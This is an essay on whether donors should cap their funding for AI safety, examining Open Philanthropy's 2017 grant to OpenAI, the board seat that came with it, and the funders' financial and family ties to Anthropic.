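# Should the risk of doing harm limit philanthropic funding for AI safety?

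## The argument for a cap and what it assumes

AI safety is the field of research, training and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Charitable donors have paid for part of it since the mid-2010s, and some of the largest also support other causes, such as malaria prevention or the welfare of farm animals. Such donors usually decide how to divide their money by asking where the next dollar would do the most good. This is complicated for AI safety because a grant meant to make AI safer may make it more dangerous, for example by helping a company build more capable systems sooner.

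Some critics believe this has already happened. A donor who agrees with them could adopt a cap, which is an upper limit on the share of total giving that may go to AI safety, whatever the estimated value of the next AI grant. A cap makes a difference when the donor has already counted the possible harm and still thinks the AI grant is the best use of the money, but declines it because of the limit. A donor who turns down an AI grant because a malaria grant looks better doesn't need a cap to do so.

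### Open Philanthropy and how it divides money

Most of the dispute concerns one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which directs most of the charitable giving by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice*, a November 2025 Associated Press report in The Independent, it had by then directed more than $4 billion of their money. More than $580 million of that went to AI safety, including $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. On those figures, AI safety has received roughly a seventh of the total, so a cap of, say, 20% would not have limited the couple's giving over the whole period, though it might have in particular years.

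Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the name changed because the organisation, which had worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, now advises many donors. Each of its former programmes has become a fund that outsiders can join. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre at Stanford University, that other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving reports directing over $1 billion that year. Other donors, as well as the couple, therefore now face the question of how much should go to AI.

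Open Philanthropy has practised hits-based giving in choosing individual grants, which means accepting that many will fail in return for a small chance of very large success. In *Hits-based giving*, Holden Karnofsky (2016), who was then running the organisation, compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with one that had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented (each outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up), and he regarded them as equally promising. *OpenAI General Support*, Open Philanthropy's public explanation of the 2017 grant, uses the same reasoning when it defends the grant's unusual size partly by citing a willingness to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact".

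Open Philanthropy divides money among causes through worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, instead of only its best guess. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving, such as the belief that chickens matter morally, or that most of what a donor achieves lies in the distant future.

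Karnofsky's case for dividing a budget among worldviews rests largely on uncertainty and diminishing returns. For example, one of ten worldviews might be five times as good as each of the others, and ten times as much money in any one of them might do only twice as much good. If one share of the budget does an amount of good X in an ordinary worldview, putting one share in each of the ten does 5X + 9X = 14X, while putting all ten shares in the best one does 2 × 5X = 10X. But he thought dividing the money made no sense for an individual giving $100,000 a year, or for someone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

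Worldview diversification keeps AI from absorbing the whole budget, but unlike a cap set at a fixed percentage, the limit moves as returns change. Open Philanthropy's practice was to fund a cause until returns fell off steeply or another cause offered clearly better ones. In 2016 Karnofsky guessed that for a cause like AI risk this point lay in the tens of millions of dollars a year. In a later appeal to other donors, which Coefficient Giving still publishes under the Open Philanthropy name, the organisation admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work, and said it was trying to catch up.

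### The argument in five steps

No author discussed in this section makes the whole case for a cap. The version below combines claims that different people have made separately and adds the reasoning that connects them.

1. Money given to AI safety has a substantial chance of doing net harm.
2. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, and the ties between its funders and Anthropic, another company that builds the most capable AI models, are evidence of this.
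3. The harm could be very large.
4. Money in other causes protects against it.
5. So a donor should cap AI safety's share of giving.

The claims about the chance of harm, the evidence for it and its size are factual, but nobody can check them directly because they depend on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. The claim that other causes protect the donor is partly factual, because it depends on whether malaria grants do well in the circumstances where AI grants backfire. It is also partly a judgement about how to decide, because it assumes that good done in one place makes up for harm done in another. The conclusion is entirely about how to decide, so someone could accept every factual claim in the argument and still reject it.

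### A wasted grant and a harmful one

Sign uncertainty is doubt about whether an action's total effect is good or bad, rather than about how large a good effect is. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written when Joe Biden was president-elect, uses the term and gives examples. One example is tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Another is acceleration, which means AI reaching a given level of capability sooner. Acceleration could make politics less zero-sum by speeding up economic growth, but it would also leave less time to develop and test safeguards. In such cases, a donor may be confident of achieving the immediate goal without knowing whether it would do more good than harm.

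Two $1 million grants in the same document show why this differs from the ordinary risk of failure. The units measure social benefit on an arbitrary scale.

| | No effect | +100 units | −100 units | Expected value | Cost per expected unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 60% | 40% | – | 40 | $25,000 |
| Grant B | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 | $50,000 |

The two grants are equally likely to succeed and would do the same amount of good if they did, so a donor who considers only those two things would rate them equally. Yet B is worth half as much as A because it could also do great harm, even though it is twice as likely to do great good. If the harmful outcome were −200 instead of −100, B would be worth nothing, and if it were any worse, the donor would do better to keep the money. Open Philanthropy concluded that its own method, hits-based giving, can absorb more failures that have no impact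 than failures that have a negative impact.

The problem is worse for the long-odds grants that hits-based donors seek out. Karnofsky's grant has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and, by his estimate, a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Suppose 1 of those 90 percentage points is really a chance of causing 50,000 deaths. The expected value then falls from 500 lives saved to zero. If the chance of causing those deaths is 0.5% instead, the expected value is 250 lives saved. Very few people could tell a 1% chance from a 0.5% chance in a matter like this, yet that difference determines whether the grant has any expected value.

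Making many such grants does not remove the difficulty. Ten grants like A can at worst achieve nothing, but ten grants like B have about a 15% chance of doing more harm than good in total if their results are independent. If they all succeed or fail together because they rest on the same idea about AI, the chance is 20%, the same as for a single grant.

In his essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky tells grantmakers to consider the worst damage a project could plausibly do if it were misguided, and to let that govern how cautiously they proceed. But his worked example includes no harmful outcome, and he notes that he chose his historical examples of philanthropic "hits" by the size of their impact and not by whether it was good. Readers assumed that failed grants do no harm. Peter Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, summarised the approach as one where 90% of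 grants have "zero impact" and the rest make up for them. Tolerating a 90% failure rate is sensible if a failed grant costs only the money, but much harder to defend if a few of the failures do damage on the scale of the successes.

The figure of 20 for Grant B already includes the harm, so the table alone does not justify a cap. A donor who maximises expected value will fund B unless another option offers more than 20 units per million dollars. Open Philanthropy similarly passed over goals when it could not tell whether their net effect would be good or bad, and described this as normal cost-benefit analysis. A donor needs a further reason to adopt a cap, such as a belief that harm one causes should count for more than good one fails to do, or so much distrust of one's own estimates that a fixed limit seems safer than acting on them.

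### Who holds which premise

The most useful evidence on the chance of harm comes from the funder. Open Philanthropy reported meeting sign uncertainty more often in AI governance, which covers the policies and institutions that shape how AI affects society, than in some of its other areas. It gave technical work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) as an example of an area with less sign uncertainty, though still some. It thought that even the governance work it admired had probably improved the odds of a good outcome only very slightly, "typically with some remaining sign uncertainty". Open Philanthropy thus admitted doubt, but it came well short of saying that the chance of net harm is substantial. It responded without limiting AI's share of its funding, by moving money within the field towards research on which goals are worth pursuing, towards goals it had come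 to think beneficial, and towards training people and giving advice.

Soon after the grant to OpenAI, Hoffman wrote in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that he thought it likely that OpenAI and its rival DeepMind were mostly not working on problems relevant to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In that case, he argued, presenting their work as a route to safe superintelligence would draw attention and money away from the groups working on the real problem. This could do harm even without speeding up AI. The more common complaint is about acceleration. Karnofsky discussed it, and whether he regretted the grant, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that, other things equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI had also done a number of good things.

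The ties to Anthropic mainly raise doubts about whether people close to the funder can judge AI companies impartially. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* notes that Karnofsky now works there. Such ties do not show that any grant did harm. To argue that, a critic would have to trace what the money or the people changed.

The stakes are less disputed. Open Philanthropy focused on "transformative AI", by which it meant software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. A donor who funds AI safety because so much is at risk can hardly deny that a mistake might also matter a great deal. But a grant's effect also depends on how much it changes the odds. A grant that shifts the probability of a catastrophe by one in a million does harm or good equal to a millionth of the catastrophe. A critic who claims that a grant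 did great harm therefore has to show that it changed the odds appreciably, and so does a funder who claims that it did great good.

The idea that funding other causes protects against the harm has the weakest support in these writings. Karnofsky considered the comparison with investors, who diversify to make their returns less variable, and mostly set it aside. He wrote that a philanthropist who fails to do any good suffers no special consequence like bankruptcy. That is a fair answer to the fear of wasting money, but it doesn't address the fear of doing damage.

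His calculations for worldview diversification have the same gap. In one variation, which Open Philanthropy printed as a footnote, one of the ten worldviews, not known in advance, is worth 1,000X and another is worth nothing. Spreading the money then achieves at least 1,008X, against an expected 208X or so from backing the apparent best. If the worthless worldview instead does harm of 1,000X and his other assumptions stay the same, spreading achieves between 8X and 12X, and concentrating achieves 8X on average. Nearly all the advantage of spreading disappears, because a donor who backs every worldview is certain to back the harmful one. A defender of the cap therefore needs other causes to be a hedge in the strict sense, doing well in the circumstances where AI grants do badly, and spreading money does not guarantee that.

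Coefficient Giving draws nearly the opposite conclusion about a cap. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, it justifies its spending on the grounds that companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety. In its appeal to other donors, it acknowledged that philanthropic funding for AI safety is concentrated in itself and Good Ventures, and that they have blind spots. As a remedy, it proposed that more donors enter the field and make their own funding decisions.

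## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and its results

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, in three yearly payments of $10 million. OpenAI was then a nonprofit less than two years old that worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that the money was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it as it chose. The grant also began a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

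OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement instead. A grant for safety research would have been easier to defend against the charge of accelerating AI development, though it could still have freed other funds for work on capabilities (what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safe they are).

### What Open Philanthropy expected to gain

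Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from OpenAI's use of the money. It thought general support would probably be beneficial on its own, but the case for the grant depended on the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Good Ventures gave the same reason in its notice of the grant.

Through the grant, Open Philanthropy wanted to become closely involved with an organisation likely to build transformative AI. Few organisations outside academia and government were explicitly trying to build it, advancing the state of the art and employing leading researchers, and OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to fit that description best. Open Philanthropy expected such organisations to be essential in giving safety researchers a good place to work, making their field respectable and shaping policy if transformative AI looked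 close. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

Open Philanthropy also had to explain why the grant was so much larger than its others in the field. One reason was that it thought AI risk would matter most if transformative AI came sooner than expected, within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

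The same argument implies that speeding OpenAI up would do the most damage in the futures where a seat there was most valuable. If AI arrives early, there is little time to prepare, so each month lost to acceleration matters more. Open Philanthropy did not discuss acceleration in its explanation of the grant. The closest it came was a past disagreement over OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, which concerned who gets the technology and had little to do with how soon it arrives. Open Philanthropy thought broad distribution might reduce the risks, but that keeping some breakthroughs secure might also prove important.

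Open Philanthropy may have privately weighed the most obvious downside of the grant, that it could speed up AI development. It wrote that explaining its full thinking about the grant's size would be "prohibitively difficult", and Karnofsky later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that his organisation often tried very hard to understand the downsides before big decisions. But a reader in 2017 could not check its estimate of that risk, or tell whether it had made one.

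Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were among Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties matter because Open Philanthropy based its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading candidates largely on its technical advisers' opinions, and it consulted its advisers again about the grant itself. It also talked to other AI labs and to safety organisations, but it didn't say how much weight it gave to anyone's advice.

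### How much of OpenAI's budget it was

Open Philanthropy said it was comfortable with the proportion of OpenAI's funding it was providing, but did not say what the proportion was. The table gives an estimate based on OpenAI's tax returns, which are available in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, and on the assumption that OpenAI received and recorded $10 million of the grant in each of the three years.

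| Year | Donations to OpenAI | Grant's share of donations | OpenAI's spending | Grant as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $33.2 million | 30% | $28.7 million | 35% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | 20% | $51.5 million | 19% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | 30% | $3.3 million (nonprofit only) | not meaningful |
| All three | $116.7 million | 26% | – | – |

The grant came to about a quarter of what OpenAI received from donors over those years. It was also between two-thirds and four-fifths of what Elon Musk gave. Musk, a co-founder who later sued OpenAI, was its biggest backer in 2017. He testified that he gave roughly $38 million in donations and rent payments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Court filings put his total above $44 million over five years, according to Observer's *The Real Stakes Behind Elon Musk’s Showdown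 with Sam Altman* (2026).

The yearly figures are uncertain. OpenAI's 2018 tax return included $20 million of revenue that was absent from its audited accounts, according to tax data published by Civic Intelligence. If the audited total of $30.0 million is the better measure, the grant was a third of that year's income rather than a fifth. The nonprofit's 2019 spending of $3.3 million can't be used for this comparison because it excludes any spending by the separate company OpenAI set up that year.

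Some of the donated money seems never to have reached that company. TechCrunch's *The nonprofits accelerating Sam Altman's AI vision* (2023) concluded from tax filings that the nonprofit kept control of all its financial assets and used none of its money to spin out the business. According to ProPublica, it still had net assets of $18.6 million at the end of 2022. Nobody can say which donors that money came from, but if the same share of each donor's money remained, it included between $4 million and $5 million of the $30 million grant. Most of the grant had probably been spent on running the lab.

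### Whether OpenAI would have had the money anyway

The grant made up a quarter of the donations, but it may have accounted for less than a quarter of the progress, since OpenAI might have found the money elsewhere. Moskovitz addressed this in online comments after rereading correspondence from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. He put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", which is hard to dispute because OpenAI had already been operating for more than a year. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company. Its other early funders might also have given more. He hoped that the grant had slowed AI down, and he was quite sceptical that it had sped AI up.

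Moskovitz also recalled that Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, was relaxed about the offer and would not have minded a refusal. Moskovitz was responding to people who suspect that OpenAI would have given up a board seat only if its other options were worse. He said that board seats for major early backers are normal and that a young organisation gives up little by granting them.

Evidence from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit makes part of this harder to believe. According to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026), Altman described running OpenAI "on a shoestring" with very little cash in reserve. OpenAI had hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, from a group of major donors that included Good Ventures. If Musk, the largest backer, had stopped his regular payments and fundraising had reached only about half its goal, it is doubtful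 that the other donors would have covered Open Philanthropy's share as well. Altman may still have been relaxed when the two sides discussed the grant, before much of this happened.

The tax returns support Altman's description. At the end of 2017 OpenAI's net assets equaled three months of that year's spending, and at the end of 2018 they equaled about two weeks' worth. Without the first two payments, OpenAI would have ended 2018 owing about $18 million more than it owned, assuming it didn't replace the money or change its spending. To avoid that, it would have had to spend less or find investors sooner.

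The grant's effect depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. If OpenAI would have cut its spending, the grant sped up its research. If it would have turned to investors a year earlier, the grant may have delayed its change into a business with far more money.

By the investor Vinod Khosla's account in Fortune (2026), he put $50 million into OpenAI at a valuation of $1 billion when Altman needed other money after falling out with Musk, so private money was available. But the investment was twice as large as any first investment his firm had made, and he sent his own investors a letter apologising for how foolhardy it looked. With less research to show, OpenAI might have had a harder time finding an investor like him.

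One critic of Moskovitz's view compared this kind of research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to bring in large investors. On the donations in the table, OpenAI could afford 87 draws without the grant and 117 with it, so the grant raises its chance of at least one success from 58% to 69%. If OpenAI had been able to use the $1 billion that Musk had once pledged, 30 more draws would have made almost no difference. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the shortage of cash matters to the argument. A defender of the grant can reply that investors often back a lab on much smaller signs of progress, so OpenAI did not need one big success before its money ran out.

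The evidence best fits the view that the grant let OpenAI do somewhat more research in 2017 and 2018 than it otherwise could have. It doesn't show whether the grant brought forward or delayed the much larger investments that came later, which matter more. Microsoft alone invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, over 400 times the grant (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*).

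### What the board seat led to

According to ProPublica, Karnofsky was a director in every year from 2017 to 2021, so he stayed about a year after the payments ended. His vote probably counted for less over time. OpenAI named five directors on its 2017 tax return and at least nine on its 2021 return, although they may not all have served at the same time.

Most of the evidence about what Karnofsky did on OpenAI's board comes from his own side. According to Moskovitz, Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz also said it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes, and he was unsure how much anyone could legally disclose. He did not name a decision that went differently because Karnofsky was there.

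In 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could earn returns up to a limit while the nonprofit kept control. Karnofsky had a say in this as a board member, but the idea came from elsewhere. Musk testified about negotiations in 2017 over a for-profit venture, in which he thought his share should reflect how much he had given. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had also considered converting OpenAI to a for-profit without Musk, according to journal entries quoted in AI Central's *A Billion-Dollar Myth*. The founders wanted a for-profit company and needed far more money than donors were giving them. Karnofsky joined the board to look after things like the cap and the nonprofit's control over the company, and he may have influenced them, but there is no direct evidence that he did.

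Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, reportedly citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to start Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had disclosed their engagement in 2017, but it had not said what would happen to the seat if the relationship became a problem, or mentioned a fixed term or any right to choose a successor. The influence that was the main reason for the $30 million grant therefore depended on Karnofsky being able to stay.

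Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. Some observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her. If he did, the grant kept some influence after he left the board, though through her judgement rather than any formal right.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors, including Toner, voted to remove him, so the outcome could have been different with someone else in her seat. Staff protested, and Altman was back within days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to remove him, then left the board.

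It isn't clear that the directors dismissed Altman over the concerns that the grant was supposed to bring to the board. OpenAI said in a statement in Fortune (2024) that an outside review had concluded the decision did not rest on worries about product safety or the pace of development. But a lack of candour can also affect safety. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reported testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. A director who cared about safety would want to know about that, whatever the formal reason for the dismissal.

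The grant may have contributed one of the four votes, through a recommendation that Karnofsky may or may not have made. Even if it did, it is hard to judge whether the effect was good or bad. The vote showed that the board was willing to use its power over the chief executive, but its failure led to the loss of two of the directors who had been most willing to use that power.

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated social purpose. According to Observer, the nonprofit now holds 26% of it. Musk's lawyer told the jury that the nonprofit was only nominally in charge. Neither Karnofsky nor Toner was on the board by then, and OpenAI had been raising money from investors for years. The restructuring came eight years after the grant, and the only visible connection between them is the failed dismissal.

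The courts have not settled whether OpenAI betrayed its original purpose, so neither Open Philanthropy's critics nor OpenAI's defenders can cite a ruling on that question. In May 2026 a federal court dismissed Musk's claims after the jury found that he had filed them too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### The verdicts on the grant

Ben Hoffman objected within weeks of the grant becoming public. He worried that OpenAI would draw attention away from the real problem. He also argued that DeepMind had a comfortable lead, so it could stop and check its work. If OpenAI's research did lead towards superintelligence and made it a credible rival, each company might skip precautions for fear that the other would get there first. He also thought that OpenAI would help others catch up by publishing its results.

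Readers disputed Hoffman's picture of the field, pointing out that Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups before OpenAI existed, and that DeepMind's victories at the board game Go had done far more than OpenAI to spur investment in Asia. Hoffman conceded that he might have overrated DeepMind, but noted that Open Philanthropy seemed to see the field as he did. This was a fair reply, because if many groups could build transformative AI, OpenAI did less to start a race, but a seat on its board was also worth less than Open Philanthropy had supposed.

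His prediction about openness has not held up well. By 2026 Musk's lawyer was complaining that OpenAI had failed to open-source its technology. The worry about rivalry looks better in hindsight, but it is mostly an objection to OpenAI's existence. It counts against the grant only if the grant made OpenAI a stronger rival than it would otherwise have been, and the evidence for that is the cash shortage of 2017 and 2018.

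Hoffman's complaint about Karnofsky's attention applies more directly to the grant. He observed that Open Philanthropy did not seem to think OpenAI was short of money and was paying for the chance to influence it. This meant a good part of the time Karnofsky could give to AI safety would now go to OpenAI. The grant was also larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four safety organisations combined. These drawbacks did not depend on what OpenAI did later.

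At the other extreme, a commenter in a 2023 online discussion called it quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had ever made, judged by its counterfactual impact. The commenter argued that influence over OpenAI had come cheaply and had led to more emphasis on alignment. They thought the money itself had little effect, and that the main danger was that the grant amounted to an endorsement, which encouraged people worried about AI to work there.

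The disagreement that followed was largely about how to trade speed against safety. The commenter thought the grant would have been an excellent trade if it had made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, but admitted that the true acceleration was probably much greater. A sceptic replied that even a 0.1% speed-up might outweigh the 5%. If transformative AI is 20 years away, 0.1% is about a week. Two people could agree on everything the grant did and still disagree about whether the harm of losing a week of preparation outweighs the benefit of one leading company paying slightly more attention to safety.

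On 18 November 2023, after Altman lost his job, a participant in that discussion still thought that buying influence had been a good bet, but feared that he would return and remove the safety-minded directors. The departures of Toner and McCauley largely confirmed that fear.

Karnofsky discussed the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast ten months before the dismissal, in an interview dated 3 January 2023 in Metacast's *Holden Karnofsky* (2023). He did not agree that the grant had been net negative, though he added "but I don't know". He thought OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks of advanced AI than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall record, because much of its purpose had been to take part in early decisions, not just to help OpenAI grow.

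His overall verdict is often repeated, but the sentence is garbled in the podcast's transcript. There, he says he does not look back on the grant as one of the better ones, "not one of the worse ones". He may well have meant that it was one of the better ones, which would fit what he had just said. Quoting the sentence as an admission of regret would be unfair, but it is too unclear to count as a firm endorsement.

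His defence depends a good deal on what company would have taken OpenAI's place. That is a fair point in judging OpenAI, but it helps less in defending the grant. If OpenAI would have existed without the grant, as Moskovitz believes, then the benefits of having OpenAI instead of a less careful company aren't results of the grant either. That leaves the influence of the board seat, and the people who say it was valuable have given few details.

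### Open Philanthropy's own tests

Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it would review the grant informally each year, and more deeply if it was considering renewal after three years. It would mainly ask whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing the risks of advanced AI, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. It would also ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or how Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and how far OpenAI's leaders shared Open Philanthropy's views on AI risk.

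OpenAI has plainly remained a leading group, with roughly 800 million weekly users according to Fortune. Staying a leading group was a test of whether the partnership was still worth having, but it can't show that the grant did good. If the grant sped OpenAI up, that would have helped it pass the test.

The record on shared views is poor, at least by 2023, when a former Open Philanthropy employee on the board voted to dismiss the chief executive. It would have looked better in 2020, when the three-year grant ended and Karnofsky was still a director. However, Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it would not be surprised by disagreements with OpenAI's leaders.

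There is little evidence that the partnership changed OpenAI. Karnofsky and Moskovitz both believe it had benefits, but Karnofsky held the board seat, Moskovitz paid for it, and neither has described a specific policy or decision that resulted from it. Confidentiality may be the reason, and directors often exert influence by preventing bad decisions. Still, Open Philanthropy had asked for "concrete differences", and outsiders can't confirm any.

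Karnofsky and Hoffman disagree about whether OpenAI has been a positive force overall, and the tax returns and court exhibits are not enough to settle the question.

Open Philanthropy seems not to have renewed the grant at close to its original size. Donations to OpenAI's nonprofit fell to $2.7 million in 2020 and to a few thousand dollars in each of the next two years. This doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI failed the review, since by then it was raising money from investors and needed donations much less. Open Philanthropy's page on the grant contains no review results.

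All of these tests were for deciding whether to give OpenAI more money. None of them checked whether the money already given was doing harm, and Open Philanthropy did not describe anything it would do if it was, such as withholding the remaining payments. Declining to renew is an adequate response to a grant that has achieved nothing, but if this grant did speed up OpenAI's research, much of that effect came in 2017 and 2018, well before the decision on renewal was due.

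## Financial and personal ties to Anthropic

Critics of the OpenAI grant often cite Anthropic as a second leading AI company that people worried about AI helped to create. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. They left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan 2026).

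A critic who says that Open Philanthropy "backed" Anthropic could mean that it made a grant, that its funders bought shares, that its people sat on the board, or that its staff had friends, relatives and former colleagues there. A cap on AI giving would have limited only grants, and there is no sign that Open Philanthropy ever made one to Anthropic. A Forbes India profile of Cari Tuna describes Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and an investment by Moskovitz in Anthropic, but mentions no grant to Anthropic. Anthropic was selling shares within months of its founding, so it had little need for grants.

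### The first investors

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, led the round (Anthropic, 2021). Other investors included Moskovitz, James McClave, the nonprofit Center for Emerging Risk Research, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Anthropic's announcement gave no individual amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much Moskovitz invested.

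Anthropic said it would use the money for computationally intensive research on making large AI systems steerable, interpretable and robust. Dario Amodei also said the goal was to "build more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them, so anyone who read the announcement would have known that Anthropic meant to advance capabilities as well as safety.

The following year Anthropic, which then had about 40 employees, raised $580 million in a second round led by Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried, who is now in prison, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to causes favoured by effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good). Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Anthropic did not list Moskovitz among this round's investors.

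Moskovitz could defend the investment as he defended the OpenAI grant, by saying other people would have paid. Tallinn was already leading the round, Schmidt was rich enough to cover any gap, and the founders' record at OpenAI included GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time. But money can matter more when it comes early, and Tuna told Forbes India that the couple invested "before it was obvious" that AI labs would make money. Moskovitz probably made Anthropic's start easier, but it is hard to believe the company would have failed without him.

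Critics have a better case against the safety-minded investors as a group than against Moskovitz alone. Without Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Bankman-Fried, both rounds would have lost their lead investors. Each could truthfully say that the others would have covered the missing share, even if Anthropic could not have started on the same terms if all of them had declined. Ordinary investors might have replaced them, perhaps later and with more pressure to release products.

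Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its prospectus in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its entire first funding round was less than 0.1% of that.

### Board seats, a marriage and changes of job

Moskovitz was also a board observer at Anthropic, which let him attend board meetings but not vote. The New York Times reported this on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, in an article headlined *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, which Jacobine (2026) quoted at length.

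Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in AI governance, had a vote on Anthropic's board until May 2024, when he stepped down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. His seat is the closest parallel to Karnofsky's on OpenAI's board, although no grant came with it.

The family tie is at least as important as the financial ones. Karnofsky was still one of Open Philanthropy's leaders when his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped to start Anthropic, where she is president. He has since joined the company himself, which The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) cites as a reason for suspicion. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports a Forbes estimate that Amodei's fortune reached $22.8 billion on the first day of trading. She and the other founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity,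 but the rest is still an enormous sum. Karnofsky had a serious conflict of interest, whether or not it changed any grant, because his household had a large stake in one AI company's success while he was helping to set Open Philanthropy's priorities in AI.

Other staff have made the same move. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith describes joining Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and leaving it to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Such moves are common in small fields, and people who care about AI safety have good reasons to want to work at the companies that build the models. But a grantmaker who might later want a job at Anthropic has a reason not to offend it, and selling shares does not remove that reason.

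### What happened to the stake

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to put any "significant financial return" back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

The value of the shares is uncertain. Forbes estimated it at about $500 million in mid-November 2025. Forbes later put the holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. A 0.8% stake would have been worth $7.7 billion in May 2026, when Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. It would have been worth $14 billion after Anthropic's first day of trading in November, when the company's value was about $1.75 trillion, and about $8 billion at the end of that month, when the company's value had slipped towards $1 trillion.

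These are upper limits, and the true figures may be much lower. A 0.8% stake is worth $500 million only if Anthropic is worth about $62 billion, but by February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion. Unless its value rose sixfold in three months, either the $500 million estimate was out of date when Forbes published it or the stake is well below 0.8%. If the estimate was right and Anthropic was already worth close to $380 billion in November 2025, the couple's nonprofit held about 0.13%, worth a little over $2 billion at the flotation. The New York Times said only that the stake would be worth billions, which fits either percentage.

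The couple have not said clearly which nonprofit owns the shares. Moskovitz wrote in September 2026 that the shares were "entirely in our foundation", which most readers would take to mean Good Ventures, but two months later his spokesman declined to tell the New York Times which nonprofit it was. Good Ventures' latest available tax return, which reports $10.1 billion in assets, names hundreds of public companies but groups private investments under general headings, so it does not show whether the foundation holds Anthropic shares.

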